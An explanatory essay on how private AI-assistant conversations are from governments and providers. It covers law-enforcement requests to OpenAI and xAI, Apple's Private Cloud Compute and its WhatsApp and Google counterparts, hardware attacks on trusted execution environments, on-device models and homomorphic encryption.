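OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the content of a chat. A subpoena can be enough for other account information. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed content from 84 accounts. It also received 224 requests for other information and disclosed data on 307 accounts. It granted one of the ten emergency requests it received. About 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so governments obtained the content of roughly one account in ten million.

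These numbers are small, but they reflect what governments have requested so far, and one request could cover many more people. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. A suspect had told an undercover agent about some ChatGPT prompts, including one asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The Department of Homeland Security gave OpenAI the prompts and asked who had written them.

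EFF wants AI companies to resist "reverse" orders like this one when they aren't limited to particular people, though this one sought a single user. Stanford CIS (2025), a law school centre, asked whether OpenAI can search every user's history for a given prompt, how far back it can search, and how much work that takes. If the search is easy, police could seek everyone who had asked about a certain drug or a planned protest. As with a geofence warrant, the paperwork would take about the same effort whether the search found one person or 10,000.

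According to Stanford CIS (2026), the FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the Grok assistant. That case was closer to an ordinary email search. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, describes it as an open question whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for chats, though the panellists thought it should. The Supreme Court's June 2026 Chatrie ruling strengthens their argument, but it concerned location records.

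### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

A company can't hand over conversations that it doesn't have and can't read. In 2024 Apple introduced a service designed to put it in that position. When an iPhone needs a larger AI model than it can run itself, it sends the request to special servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The phone finds out which servers it can trust. Each server gives it a signed statement of the software it is running, called an attestation. The phone compares this with a public log, to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't secretly remove them. It refuses to use a server whose software isn't in the log.
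2. The phone attaches a single-use token to the request, which proves that it comes from a genuine user without revealing which one.
3. Another company's relay removes the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, offers a small group of servers without knowing who is asking.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. One of them runs the model and returns the answer. Apple's staff can't log in to watch, and the server can send out only certain approved measurements and logs.
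5. The server deletes the request once it has answered. It also changes its storage keys at every restart, so nobody can read anything left on the disk.

The token relies on a blind signature. The phone picks a random number m and a secret number r. It sends Apple m·r^e, where e belongs to Apple's public key and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large public number. Apple checks that the phone is genuine and signs the number by raising it to its private exponent d, which gives m^d·r. The phone divides by r and has m^d, a valid signature on m. Apple never saw m, so it can't tell which phone the token came from when somebody uses it. (The real system adds further steps to prevent forgery.)

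Apple promises to publish each version of the server software within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A secret order to record one customer would therefore be hard to carry out, because Apple would have to write recording software and put it in the public log, and it couldn't direct that customer to the servers running it. But Apple also writes the phone software that checks servers against the log. A government that could force Apple to send one person a doctored update could bypass these protections.

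Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security company, warned that Apple could hardly keep its promise to retain nothing if it ever used these servers for training. A model that learns from users' requests keeps traces of them in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### The price of one chosen person

Apple uses the relay, the tokens and the blind routing to achieve what it calls non-targetability, which means that an attacker should not be able to target a particular user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system, which Apple would probably detect. In an ordinary online service, a single application server often holds the password to the entire customer database, so a hacker who breaks into one such server can look up any customer.

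Suppose instead that a service has 10,000 servers and sends each request to one of them at random. It has 100 million users, who each make 20 requests a day. An attacker who controls one server would see about 200,000 requests a day, but less than one a year from any particular person. To see half of that person's requests, the attacker would need to control 5,000 servers, and would then see half of everybody else's too. (Apple's phones encrypt each request for several servers, so an attacker who could also collect the traffic would need fewer.)

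If compromising each server cost $10,000, reading half of one journalist's requests would cost $50 million. If each attempt had a 1-in-1,000 chance of discovery, the attacker would have about a 1-in-150 chance of going unnoticed.

Unlike most defences that raise the cost of surveillance, non-targetability also helps known dissidents, because an attacker must pay for an attack on the whole population to reach one person. But spread across the 100 million users, the same attack would cost only 50 cents each. Once the attacker has paid the high fixed cost, surveilling each additional user costs almost nothing, so ordinary users depend on the attack being too large to hide.

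A request may also identify its author. An email that somebody wants summarized, for example, probably contains names. An attacker who controls a few servers couldn't choose whose requests reach them, but could use a language model to pick out interesting people from the requests that arrive. Non-targetability makes the servers a bad way to get one person's conversations, but it doesn't protect that person's phone, which a government can still hack for far less money.

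### WhatsApp and Google

Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp in April 2025, in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, and Google followed in November with Private AI Compute. WhatsApp uses its system to summarise unread messages and suggest replies. Since 2026 it has also used the system for private conversations with Meta's assistant, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Google uses its system for features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings, according to its *Private AI Compute*.

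Both rely on trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated parts of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. The table compares the three systems using the companies' own descriptions, including Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
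| Keeps the request afterwards | No | No | No |
| Lets staff log in to the protected system | No | No | No |
| Hides the user | Outside relay and anonymous tokens | The same, but some later traffic goes directly to Meta | Outside relay and anonymous tokens |
| What outsiders can inspect | All server software | Programs, but not models or their standing instructions | Digests of programs, plus an audit |
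| Processors | Apple's own; since 2026 also Intel and Nvidia | AMD and Nvidia | AMD and Google's own |

Google's users have to take the most on trust. A digest, a short fingerprint of a program, shows that the program has changed but not what it does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later. The security company NCC Group examined parts of the system for Google and published *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025). According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), NCC Group found that someone who timed traffic through the relay could in some circumstances work out who had sent a request. Google rated the risk low because so many people use the system at once that their traffic is hard to separate.

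WhatsApp can't send all traffic through the relay. When later traffic goes directly to the chosen server, Meta may see the user's IP address. WhatsApp then relies on choosing servers at random from a large enough pool and limiting how often a phone can retry, because anyone who could force enough retries could steer a person to a particular server.

WhatsApp's protected system also sends some data outside by design. When the assistant needs to search the web, it sends a query that Meta and a search company can read. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's name. Five hundred characters are still enough to mention a rare illness and a small town, which together could identify the user. Users can see the queries afterwards or turn web search off.

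Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), based on an independent audit of the system, explains that attestation covers only what the hardware has measured. If a server also loads a settings file that nobody measured, someone can tamper with the server and the phone can still receive a valid attestation. Developers therefore have to measure everything important and distrust the rest.

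In June 2026 Apple announced a new Siri that runs partly on Google's servers, using models Apple developed from Google's Gemini technology. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that there are five models and that a request may stay on the phone or go to Apple's or Google's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the same rules apply at Google, but that the full protections would be phased in during the summer test period. For smaller companies, InfoQ (2025) points to OpenPCC, a free framework for building similar private AI services.

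Assistants also need more data than they used to. Sullivan (2026) notes in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that the new Siri needs personal information Apple had kept separate for years in order to complete tasks across several apps. Private servers can protect that information while the model uses it, but the clinic still gets the patient's name if the assistant books an appointment there.

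### Attacks with a soldering iron

A trusted execution environment encrypts the data that the processor stores in separate memory chips. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that a device fitted between the processor and the memory could still reveal secrets (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They built the device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

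The attack works because the encryption always turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled text. The researchers could work out keys by recognising repeats. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which the company running the server has but a distant hacker seldom does.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses for its attestations, which let them make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. They also ran AI programs without any protection while presenting a valid Nvidia attestation borrowed from another computer. They took a signing key from a program inside the protected memory on AMD's newest processors. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier but worked on an older kind of memory, according to The Hacker News (2025).

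SC Media reported that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the protection they promise for these products, and that neither planned to issue a fix. Intel indicated that a software update couldn't change the memory encryption in existing processors. The researchers advise checking that a server is in a secure building, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one.

Attackers who take only the keys that one server is using can read the conversations of the people on that server. Meta acknowledges that each of WhatsApp's protected virtual machines serves several users, so breaking into one machine could expose all of its users.

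A stolen attestation key can do more damage, because it lets the attacker set up a false server. An outsider would still have to redirect people's requests to it, but the company that controls the routing could send everyone's requests to false servers, and a government might force it to. The systems most need to prevent this, because they promise to keep data from the company itself.

Lists of approved machines limit the danger. Apple keeps a public ledger of the Google hardware it uses, and for the most sensitive parts it requires attestations that depend on at least two independent manufacturers. WhatsApp now also logs the identities of its authorised servers. If phones accept only listed servers, a key extracted from a second-hand computer is useless. An attacker would need to extract a key from a server in the data centre, and could then impersonate only that server. In the example with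 10,000 servers, that server would normally receive one request in 10,000. Apple says that outsiders can check the routing statistically, so a much larger share should be noticeable.

The fall in equipment cost from $170,000 to $1,000 matters less for a broad attack than it seems, because attackers could reuse one device but would still have to open thousands of locked machines unnoticed. Meta excludes attacks on its attestation method from its threat model on the grounds that they would require the hardware makers' help. The Intel result makes that look optimistic, although Chuang and colleagues didn't extract the AMD attestation key that WhatsApp relies on.

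### Keeping the model on the phone

A model that runs entirely on the user's phone sends no requests to anyone. Apple points out that data kept only on people's devices has no central point of attack. A watcher has to hack or seize each phone, so the per-target cost is the same as for any other data on the phone.

Memory limits what such a model can do. A model with P parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up P × b / 8 bytes. Apple's on-device model had about three billion parameters in 2025. At four bits each, a model of that size needs 1.5 gigabytes, which fits easily on a recent phone. One with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes, more memory than most phones have, and one with a trillion needs 500 gigabytes.

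Speed is a further limit, because a phone usually has to read all the parameters from memory for each token it writes. At 75 gigabytes a second, which is about what the best phones of 2025 could manage, the small model could write up to 50 tokens a second. The 30-billion-parameter model could write five, if it fitted. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't save much memory.)

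A phone can summarise messages or suggest a reply, but long research tasks still need a server. More tasks will move to the phone as models of a given size improve, but people will also want what the newest large models can do. If a company sends only the hard requests to its servers, those may be the most revealing ones.

### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, a server can work on data without ever decrypting it. A simplified version of the RSA cipher illustrates the idea. It encrypts a number a as a^e, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If a server multiplies a^e by b^e, it gets (ab)^e, the encrypted form of a times b. The server has multiplied two numbers without learning either of them or the answer. Newer ciphers also allow addition, and a computer can run a language model, at least approximately, using only additions and multiplications.

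With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted data and only the user holds the key, so a device attached to the server's memory would reveal nothing useful. The method requires a lot of computing because it adds random noise to the data for security. Every operation increases the noise, so the server has to keep doing extra work to stop it from corrupting the answer.

In *THOR* (2024), Jungho Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on an encrypted passage of 128 tokens. It took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, roughly 100,000 times longer than the few thousandths of a second it takes without encryption. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, the passage cost 33 cents, or about $2,600 per million tokens. A much better model can process a million unencrypted tokens for ten cents. Even if encrypted computing became 100 times faster, it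 would still cost 260 times as much as using the better model without encryption.

Apple already uses homomorphic encryption for small jobs, such as looking up an unknown caller's number without learning the number. Using it for conversations with a large model still takes far too much computation, so companies settle for trusted execution environments despite the attacks on them.

### Misuse and lawful investigation

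A company that can't read its users' conversations can't easily see when they are planning a crime. Operators of ordinary assistants can search their records for customers who are building malware or compiling dossiers on strangers and close their accounts, and police can ask these operators for a suspect's history. A service that keeps nothing has no history to search, and anonymous tokens prevent it from linking one request to the next.

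Supporters can reply that a service can still refuse dangerous requests. In WhatsApp's system, models inside the protected environment can classify what users send, while the design prevents Meta from seeing the result. The phone resends earlier messages in the conversation with each new one, so a classifier can analyze those too. But it can't detect that the same person has made 50 slightly suspicious requests in separate conversations.

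Tokens can limit that kind of misuse without identifying anyone, because the operator decides how many each phone receives. With 500 tokens a day, someone investigating 10,000 strangers would need at least 20 days, though the limit wouldn't stop someone investigating only one.

As with client-side scanning, users can't check what a classifier detects, because Meta doesn't let outsiders inspect its models. They have to rely on researchers to confirm that the surrounding programs never report the results. If Meta changed those programs to report them, it could scan everyone's conversations at almost no extra cost per person. The public log is meant to make such a change visible, which gives users more protection than an ordinary assistant does.

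The conversation often still exists on the phone, and police can get it from there with a warrant, as they must now do for Google's location history. They can't start with a prompt and ask who wrote it. In the Sherlock Holmes prompt case, investigators appear to have identified the suspect from other things the suspect told the undercover agent, so they may not have needed OpenAI's records.

In harder cases, somebody who plans an attack alone may tell only an assistant and then delete the conversation, leaving the police with nothing to find. But keeping the records exposes several hundred million people, and governments requested such records 75 times in six months. The case for privacy also depends on what the assistant can do. It is strong for a model that summarises family messages, because such a model gives criminals little help. It is weaker for a model that can find and exploit flaws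 in other people's software, because the operator's records may be the only sign of an attack before it happens.
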